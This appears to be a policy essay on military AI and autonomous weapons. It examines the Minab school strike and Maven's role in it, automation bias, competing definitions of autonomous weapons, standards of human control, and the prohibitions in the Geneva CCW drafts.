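On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other totals range from 156 to 182, the figure Iranian state media gave. A Tomahawk is a cruise missile that flies to a target its operators have chosen, so a ban on weapons that select their own targets would not have covered this strike.

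Most accounts agree that the basic mistake was in American databases, which listed the school as part of a military site. The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that a wall separated the school from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed and recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

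People disagree about how much the software contributed. In March 2026 officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that the compound was on a list American analysts had built up over decades, and that people would also have reviewed the target in the day or two before the strike. They added that software comparing old and new images might have caught the change. On this account, the military used too little AI in checking its targets.

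Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had played a larger role. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review said that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old records or contradictions, although it is not clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

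The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People mislabeled the building, and nobody has reported that Maven created the label. But if the officials are right, Maven moved an old mistake from a database to the top of a strike list, quickly enough that people had less time to find it. Each person in the chain could also assume that someone else or the software had already checked.

A third account complicates the idea that people simply trusted a machine too much. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)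 adds that the alerts were inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, the commanders went ahead despite warnings in the software, and a better interface would not have helped much.

The military had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Torpey reports that teams working on civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% across the Pentagon, and from ten people to one at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. None of these teams reviewed the site. A Central Command spokesman, quoted by TribLive, denied that only one person was assigned to this work but gave no other number.

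A database error does not legally excuse an attack. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Torpey, the mission concluded that the US had been reckless and had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Human Rights Watch (2026) had said in March that the strike could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". Both judgments concern the duty to take precautions.

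No official account is available to settle the dispute. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not released any findings by 26 November. Cohen's sources say the military also did not order the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, while a US official said the investigation was meant to replace it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that fits every version of events described here, so it does not show how much the person knew.

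The response has been to add more software. Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already found some. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. These checks could well prevent another mistake like the one in Minab, since a search of public maps would have found the school. They could also persuade users that the system now catches everything, which is close to what some wrongly believed in February.

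### How people treat advice from machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice with too little scrutiny. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both affect target approval, because a human check is useful only if the person sometimes rejects the software's targets and rejects the right ones.

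Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in a national security scenario. After they answered, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and all could then change their answers. The researchers compared how often people switched with how much participants knew about AI.

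People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Participants also responded to how hard the task was and to whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. A short introductory course could therefore do harm if it gives officers enough knowledge to trust a system but not enough to recognise where it fails.

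*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people in total. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

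It was reasonable for participants who were unsure to give some weight to a second opinion, since nobody had told them it was worthless. The result is still worrying for targeting, because an officer with 20 seconds and a confidence score on the screen is in much the same position. The officer often can't tell whether the advice is good without redoing the analysis.

Neither experiment used trained targeting staff with real intelligence and legal advisers. Professionals might resist bad advice better, or they might defer more after seeing the system get hundreds of easy cases right. The studies show that the bias is common and depends on training and presentation, but they don't measure how many bad targets a real reviewer would catch.

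A military could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in practice lists. If reviewers found 80 out of 100 planted errors, their review of a list with a 10% error rate would leave errors equal to about 2% of the original list. If they found only five, it would leave errors equal to 9.5% of the list, and their approval would be almost a formality.

### Two proposals for the American definition

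CSIS wants to change what counts as an autonomous weapon, arguing that the important decisions are moving from the drone to the software that directs it. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but a single small drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine's Delta system helps these crews by combining sensor data, keeping drones out of each other's way and analysing live video. CSIS expects such software to eventually make decisions along the whole chain, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon.

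Its proposal would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, whether the agent is inside a munition or "running as the software that commands one". The US directive would then apply to a program on a server that tells a hundred simple drones what to hit, even if no drone could choose a target alone.

This definition would not obviously cover Maven or Lavender. Neither is known to launch attacks, and a person approves the targets, so neither meets the "engage" half of the test. CSIS says that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and cannot yet direct thousands of drones. But the paper also says that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include Maven and many other systems. The Pentagon would have to choose between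 the definition and this broader statement.

Just Security argues for smaller changes. It says the existing categories are sound, but that the Pentagon should explain more clearly how they apply and the directive should state where AI planning agents belong, without redefining autonomy. Just Security acknowledges that AI in Iran was already advising on, or automating, steps before and after a weapon was fired. It also says individual weapons may become parts of a larger network, which would make any definition centred on the weapon harder to apply.

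This would be easier to adopt, and officers would not have to relearn the rules. But a planning agent whose suggestions people approve may not belong in any category. Saying so clearly would remove the confusion but place no more limits on the software than before.

The current draft from the Geneva talks describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that performs the critical functions without human intervention. The word "functionally" suggests that the parts need not be in one casing, so a targeting program in one country and a drone in another could count as a single system if they work as one.

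The draft would probably not cover a system in which a person approves each target, because the approval is a human intervention. The draft is less clear about an officer who approves 200 targets with one click, or a system that attacks unless someone objects within ten seconds. A government could call either one human intervention, but critics could reply that the officer did not intervene in selecting any particular target.

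The table compares four arrangements. The third column uses CSIS's proposed formal definition, and the fourth uses its broader statement about actions that can lead to a kill.

| What the software does | Current US directive | Proposed definition | Proposed broader scope | Geneva draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates fuel and munitions for a target that people chose | Not covered | Not covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |
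| Recommends targets, and a person approves each one | Software probably not covered | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Sends drones to attack unless a person objects in time | Covered if the software counts as part of the weapon | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Selects targets and sends drones with nobody involved | Covered if the software counts as part of the weapon | Covered | Covered | Covered |

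The second row describes how Lavender and Maven work, according to their users. Only the broadest version covers that row. Even then, the Pentagon might class the software as semi-autonomous because a person selects from its suggestions, and so exempt it from the senior reviews. CSIS wants faster adoption of autonomy and isn't trying to slow such systems down.

### Whether a wider definition would cover too much

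One objection to classing target-selection software as an autonomous weapon is that nearly everything a headquarters does can lead to a kill, including forecasting the weather, making maps, calculating fuel and predicting bomb damage. If all the software used for this work counted as autonomous weapons, the few officials who review new drones would have to review it too, and often, since developers may update a targeting program every few weeks. They would probably approve most of it without careful review, including the programs that deserve attention.

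This is a strong argument against the broad version of the CSIS proposal, but a much weaker one against a rule for software that proposes a particular person, building or vehicle for attack. Fuel calculators and weather forecasts don't do that. Some programs would be hard to place, such as one that only highlights "points of interest" for an analyst, but most definitions have hard cases. Britain's JSP 936 shows that a defence ministry can regulate planning tools without treating them all as weapons.

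A rule can cover targeting software without calling it a weapon. It could require developers to show how old each piece of intelligence is, and require commands to test how many bad targets their reviewers catch. The Cove suggests similar procedures for Australian units, including tagging recommendations based on suspect data and requiring a second person to approve high-risk strikes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

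Such measures mostly give people better information, and the reports about Minab suggest that information is not always enough. The Cove's tag "does not stop the strike"; it only changes the paperwork and the later review. A stricter rule would set a fixed limit on the software's role by stopping it from sending a target forward for approval if nobody had verified the target within, say, the past year. If CNN's account is right, this rule would have held back the school in Minab until someone looked at a recent photograph. It would also have held back many genuine military targets on the first day of the war, and commanders, who were in a hurry, would probably have wanted the power to switch it off.

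## Human control as a limit on autonomy

A deadline for verifying targets would limit one kind of software at one step. Many governments and campaigners want a more general rule, under which people keep enough control over the use of force whatever the weapon or program can do. Such a rule sets out what people must know and do, and need not ban any category of weapon. Compliance would depend on how tightly users confine a weapon and whether they understand it, so a highly autonomous weapon may pass where a simple one fails.

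### Three standards

The disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). The group wanted the law to require such control over each attack, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) states the principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them.

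The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token involvement, but states have not agreed on a definition. Bode and Watts propose a fairly concrete test for when a weapon is about to fire. The operators must understand how the weapon selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the choice of target and abort the attack. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on would fail this test, even if the weapon never fires without that button press.

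Under the US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", most of the work happens before the battle, when designers and testers prepare the weapon and its users learn what it can and cannot do. A commander would violate the standard by using a weapon that cannot stay within the intended time and area, or by giving it to an untrained crew. But no degree of autonomy violates the standard by itself. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that US delegations have consistently opposed writing either of the rival phrases into the Geneva text as a fixed formula.

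"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is the compromise phrase from those talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, requires it so that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It lists five measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
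- ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

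Under this draft, the people who use the weapon must know before launch roughly what it will do in that place. The open-ended munition in the earlier example would not meet this requirement because it has no perimeter. Neither would a radar hunter that could add radio masts to its own target list. But the draft uses "should" for these measures and gives no figures, and states later changed the wording. When the chair presented the group's final report in September 2026, he referred to "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate", according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

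The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. Suppose a trained crew sends the search-box munition over an empty desert. The munition has no radio link and destroys itself after 30 minutes. The US standard and the December draft would probably both allow this. Whether it meets the standard of meaningful human control depends on the version used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite scholars, including Peter Asaro, who think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The munition fails that version because nobody decides whether to attack when it finds a radar. Under a looser version, the crew's choice of a small, empty area might count as control over the attack.

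### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought that officials and engineers could not apply the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory of control. They took one from work on moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that view, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, accept that they ought to go out, and still be unable to. They lack this kind of control because their reason for going out makes no difference to what they do.

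Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to people and machines working together, and derive two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if there were children at the target. The system tracks this reason if it would detect children when they are there, not report them when they are absent, and hold fire if it detected them.

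The system must be right on the occasion in question, and it must also be one that would have been right if the facts had been different. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Similarly, if every radar in its training images stood on bare, levelled ground, a radar-hunting munition could pass its tests by detecting the ground. It might then attack a weather station on similar ground. They accept that no system will be right every time, but they do not say how reliable it has to be.

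The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be incapable of good decisions at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

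Tracing fails if no single person has both the knowledge and the responsibility it requires. For example, the programmers may know that a munition confuses radars with weather stations, but assume that only the commander is responsible for its use. The commander may accept that responsibility, but believe that the munition never makes this mistake.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude from their theory that a weapon is under meaningful human control even when a commander knows it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon is doing what the commander wants, and it is clear who is to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stricter view, on which the system must respond to reasons that justify an action, not just to those that motivate the person in charge. The commander's attack would not meet this standard.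 The original theory makes more sense as a test of responsibility, which leaves it to the law of war to forbid the attack.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon. The relevant reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers, and people can improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope safely with cyclists. This flexibility makes the theory useful for many kinds of system, but an inspector could not use it to check a particular drone. *Meaningful human control* (2021) tries to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers can build, and reports that nobody had yet specified such properties in general terms.

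### The SIPRI and ICRC measures

The most practical attempt came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, conclude that the law requires enough control for the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and to limit them as the law demands. They propose combining three types of measure:

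- Limits on the weapon's use: what it may attack and for which task, for how long and over what area, how large its effects may be, and how it shuts down or fails safely.
- Control of the environment: using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- Interaction between people and the machine: letting the user supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

The search-box munition shows how these measures can work together. With the invented figures used earlier, the software would mistake an average of 0.05 civilian vehicles inside its 10 square kilometres for military ones. If soldiers closed the roads and kept out 90% of civilian traffic, the average would fall to 0.005. If an operator also watched a video link and caught four out of five errors, it would fall to 0.001. Jamming the link would raise it back to 0.005 but no higher, because the first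 two types of measure do not depend on a radio.

One measure can therefore partly make up for the absence of another. A munition that nobody can recall needs a smaller operating area or one with fewer people in it. But this has limits, because no army can close the roads across the 7,850 square kilometres that the open-ended munition could reach in half an hour.

Boulanin and colleagues did not tie their measures to any particular technology, so the measures should remain useful as software changes. They also thought that ethical concerns might justify further limits, especially on weapons aimed at people. The second and fifth measures in the December 2025 draft closely resemble their limits on use. The draft covers the environment less fully, because it confines the weapon to a perimeter but does not require anyone to check who is inside.

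### Control over the whole targeting process

Ekelhof objects to looking for human control in a single decision, because militaries spread it over the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a guided bomb through cloud onto a set of coordinates may know very little about the building below. Analysts chose the target, lawyers reviewed it, specialists estimated the damage and a commander approved the strike. Under a rule that covered only the pilot's role, an ordinary attack would seem to involve almost no human control, and most of the points where people could prevent a mistake would be left out.

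Roorda goes further and argues that NATO's targeting procedures can provide enough control even when nobody takes part in the final attack. Roorda reasons that commanders who follow the procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that those who ignore them are to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can be in control from far away and well in advance, but they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander may be unable to do what the procedures assume. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to assess before each use, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could shut it down at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

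Ekelhof is right that most of the knowledge about a target comes from planning. But decisions made during planning control an attack only as long as the facts behind them remain true. A guided bomb hits the place analysts studied, usually soon after a final check, while an autonomous weapon may strike something they never studied, hours later. The strike on the school in Minab shows that the same problem can arise even with a conventional missile, when the information is years old and each person assumes someone else has checked it. Limits on time and area therefore matter even if one accepts Ekelhof's account, because they keep the attack close to what people knew when they approved it.

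### Air defence as a test

Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who helped write the 2012 US directive, argued in a 2015 primer for CNAS that a standard of control should not be stricter than the one existing weapons meet. A gun crew that fires at a map reference may never see the target, but few people would say the crew has lost control of its gun. A definition of control is probably wrong if most weapons that armies already use lawfully would not meet it.

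This is a reasonable check on very strict definitions. One reply is that the gun crew at least chooses where and when the shell will land, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not. Bode and Watts reply that existing weapons may be a poor model. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and studied four types involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. These weapons already select targets under human supervision, so they show what supervision is like in practice.

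The American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The two shootdowns were among the system's 11 engagements in the campaign. In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery.

Patriot's software sorts the objects its radar detects into categories, such as aircraft or types of missile, mainly by how they fly. It classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and would have threatened the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Bode and Watts relate that the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant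 just out of training.

The British inquiry found several causes, including the condition of the Tornado's own identification equipment. It also found that the software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq. The crew had been taught "to trust the Patriot system". But the US Army knew before the war that the software sometimes misclassified objects, and exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification equipment performed badly. The army had also reduced its crews' experience and training since the 1991 Gulf War because it had become so confident in the automatic mode.

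None of the three standards governed Patriot in 2003, but they can be applied in hindsight. Meaningful human control was missing on Bode and Watts's test, because the lieutenant could have refused to fire but did not know enough about the software's weaknesses to have a good reason to. Tracking failed because the software responded to a flight pattern, when it should have responded to whether the aircraft was hostile. Tracing was at best doubtful, because the junior officer who made the decision lacked the relevant knowledge that the army had.

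It is less clear whether Patriot would have met the requirements in the December 2025 draft. It had a chain of command, a defended area and an off switch, so it would have met many of them. But it would probably have failed the requirement that users can adequately anticipate its effects. Under other paragraphs of the draft, states should train crews in a weapon's limitations and reduce automation bias.

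The American standard would have allowed the automatic mode in principle. The crew's training would have been the weak point, but the military that set the amount of training would also have judged whether it met the standard. Today a Patriot battery defending a base would probably not need the senior reviews, because the directive exempts such supervised defences.

Bode and Watts conclude that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". For long periods they have too little to do, which makes it hard to stay alert. Then they may have only seconds to judge a decision without fully understanding how the software made it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, called reliable supervision of such a system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

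A person who makes the decision directly can be in much the same position. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile, which suggests to Bode and Watts that the crew was operating the air defence system manually. The crew had about ten seconds to decide, and its request for permission to fire did not get through.

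Bode and Watts, who worked with the campaign group Drone Wars UK and support a new treaty, chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show how supervision can fail but not how often it does. Operators can also make things worse. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from their own instruments. Still, the Patriot cases seriously weaken the argument that a standard is acceptable because existing weapons meet it.

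More human control can also make a defence less useful. After the shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force before firing. Hawley wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. An essay in War on the Rocks that discusses defensive systems on ships argues that control is sometimes impossible or an illusion, and that a person in the loop can make a weapon work less well.

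That is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but a weaker one against control that people exercise beforehand. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", instructions that commanders would prepare before deploying an autonomous system. A crew could, for example, restrict automatic fire to objects that fly like ballistic missiles, which few aircraft could do. This might have saved the Tornado, but the battery would have needed another way to deal with real anti-radiation missiles.

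### Whether the phrases are too vague

Critics also say that nobody could enforce such open terms, and delegates in Geneva have given them some support. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair was still asking which factors should determine the amount and timing of control after "context-appropriate" had entered the draft. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the final report's references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

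Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) defend the vagueness of "meaningful human control" as a "constructive ambiguity" that helped governments talk without first settling how autonomy differs from automation. They admit that the phrase does not specify what control requires, and they try to specify it. The law of war already depends on open terms such as "excessive" civilian harm, but violations of that standard are still hard to prove, even though courts and military lawyers have long experience with it.

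The objection applies more to the phrases than to the measures that could go with them. A military can record the size of a search area, the length of a mission and whether a crew has completed its training. Investigators would need access to those records but would not have to agree on a theory of control. Checking whether an operator understood the situation is much harder. A treaty with precise limits on area and time would therefore be easier to enforce, but it might not cover the failure that brought down the Tornado.

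### Control and red lines

A treaty can require human control, prohibit weapons that lack it, or do both. Campaigners want both. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) calls for a treaty that preserves meaningful human control over the use of force and bans weapons that select and engage targets without such control, because these weapons would "cross the threshold of acceptability". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) likewise rejects any weapon or practice that lacks such control, and warns against treating "nominal human input" as enough.

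The December draft mostly treats control as a duty. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that the draft requires control without making clear that a weapon lacking it is forbidden. If control is only a duty, a government could buy a weapon that is very hard to control and promise to manage it carefully, whereas a ban on inherently uncontrollable weapons would require the government to show that people can control the weapon before buying it.

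A ban on weapons that humans cannot control would be a red line only for weapons that are uncontrollable in every setting. Good candidates are a munition that can rewrite its own mission, with no way to lock that function, and one whose area and duration of operation nobody can limit. Most weapons can be controlled in some settings but not in others, so someone would have to weigh each use, which a red line is supposed to make unnecessary.

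The drone that seeks people is the hardest case for the view that human control is a sufficient limit. If a well-trained operator confines it to a small area with no civilians, watches it for ten minutes and can stop it at any time, it could satisfy both meaningful human control and the American standard. The December draft might exclude it, because a person is not a "military object", but only under a measure that the draft says states "should" take. By July 2026 a new draft had dropped a restriction on targets, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for states to restore it and to add an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

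The ICRC supports detailed rules on control in addition to the ban. It doubts that soldiers could use such a weapon in realistic combat without a significant risk of killing wounded or surrendering people. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and criminals, which an operator's careful control over one ten-minute mission would not prevent.

A ban on targeting people would be just as incomplete without a control standard. An army could still send a radar-hunting weapon across a whole province for a day, even with civilians near many of the radars. Limits on the area and duration of the search would address that danger, while a ban on all radar-hunting weapons would also forbid their use over an empty sea.

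## The prohibitions campaigners want and the text states have drafted

The ICRC wants a two-tier treaty that contains both kinds of rule, with bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the use of the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* summarises the position, which the ICRC announced in 2021, in three parts:

- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
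- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under human control, including limits on their targets, area, duration and scale

Under the third part, armies could use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

Several European governments also favour two tiers, but their first tier covers only weapons outside all human control, which hardly any army wants. The ICRC's first tier would cover a drone that seeks out people, even if a careful commander launched it and it worked exactly as intended.

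UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports both bans. On 25 August 2026, he and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric issued a joint appeal in which they called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, as quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), their ban on unpredictable weapons would apply when an operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, whether because of the weapon's design or what happens during use.

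### What the campaigners ask for

Stop Killer Robots demands a treaty that bans anti-personnel autonomous weapons and secures meaningful human control over the use of force in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The campaign worries that delegates in Geneva now talk so much about legal compliance that they may forget the wider importance of control. Human Rights Watch also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that lack meaningful human control.

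The campaigners therefore agree with the ICRC about weapons that target people. For the other banned group, the ICRC's test is whether people can predict what a weapon will do, while the campaigners' test is whether people control it. Suppose a munition can search a province for a day and reliably attacks only enemy radars. Its users could predict fairly well what sort of thing it would destroy, so it might escape the ICRC's ban and face only the limits on area and duration. The campaigners could still demand a ban, because nobody would know when or where it would strike. Both tests would probably give the same answer for most weapons, since people can hardly control a weapon they cannot predict.

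The ICRC asks states to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, but the campaign's August paper does not. The two also differ slightly on procedure. The ICRC (2026) asked states to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW, while the campaign cared less about the forum than about starting at once and finishing within a year.

### Target profiles, tanks and buses

The same drone can target tanks or soldiers depending on its software, so a ban on targeting people cannot just name a type of hardware. *Target profiles* (2020), by the disarmament group Article 36, suggests basing both the definition and the rules on the target profile, the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target.

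The ban that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 would cover any autonomous weapon designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover a weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person. The first phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines.

A drone with a profile for human bodies would clearly be illegal under this wording, as would one that searched for a particular man's face. A drone that homed in on mobile phones would probably be illegal too, because the phone stands for the person carrying it. But a munition that recognised tanks would remain legal, even though it would kill the crew. An operator could still pick out a soldier on a screen and send a drone after him, because a weapon whose target was selected by a person would not count as autonomous.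 A soldier on a motorcycle is harder to classify, since a profile that includes the rider's shape arguably represents both a vehicle and a person.

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature is meant to avoid strikes on objects that have stopped being lawful targets by the time the weapon strikes. The law of war allows attacks on objects that contribute to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by nature, but a bus carrying soldiers qualifies by use, and only for as long as the army is using it. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that has carried soldiers and returned to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes.

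The delay between launch and attack is a particular danger for autonomous weapons because a vehicle's use can change in that time. A tank will still be a tank half an hour after launch, but a bus that was carrying soldiers may have dropped them off. If an army borrows ten buses for hour-long journeys starting at random times, about half of those carrying soldiers when a munition is launched will have dropped them off within 30 minutes. The munition's sensors would probably detect no difference.

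This limit would not prevent every mistake, because a weapon can still misidentify an object as belonging to a military class. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher, which is a military objective by nature. Attackers must still verify that a detected object is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. Even a correctly identified tank may have a crew that is trying to surrender.

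It would also significantly restrict armies. Soldiers often travel in ordinary lorries and pickup trucks and shelter in houses. Autonomous weapons could not attack these vehicles or buildings, although people could still choose them as targets for other weapons. The search-box munition could hunt its listed radars as long as they were military models, but its maker could not retrain it to attack supply lorries.

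### How the Geneva text defines the weapons

The Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts known as the rolling text. Three versions show how it changed: the draft of 18 December 2025, the draft report of July 2026 and the report that the group adopted on 4 September. The last meeting finished in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

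In the December draft, the GGE on LAWS defined the weapons as those that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Setting the target's parameters does not count as intervening, so the search-box munition is autonomous even though its crew chooses the type of radar, the area and the time. The definition is wider than Britain's, under which such settings can count as enough human involvement. Stop Killer Robots (2025) had urged states to keep the definition broad so that they could write prohibitions and other duties within it.

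*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reproduces paragraph 25 of the adopted report, which changes the December draft's wording in several places. The paragraph describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had required the parts to be "functionally integrated".

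The chair thought that the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same as the old one, "functionally integrated", but Sari doubts this. A weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would not be functionally integrated with it if the battery could fire without the data, but the two could still be "operating together". In a network where different sensors and programs take turns finding and checking targets, the boundaries of the weapon could change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that states might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

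Before the group adopted the report, the chair rejected reading "loss of life" as an exemption for weapons aimed at equipment. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he recorded the understanding that coverage depends on a weapon's capability, not on its design purpose or primary function. A munition that can kill is therefore covered even if its crew uses it only against empty vehicles.

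Delegates also asked what the paragraph meant by a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon is still covered if people choose only a class of target and the weapon decides which members to attack. This is very close to the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Like the US directive, it leaves open what happens if the formation scatters before the weapons arrive.

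### What the text prohibits

The December draft contained four prohibitions. It banned the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". It banned the use of any autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It banned attacks on civilians and civilian objects. States were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL, except for the small numbers needed for training and for developing countermeasures.

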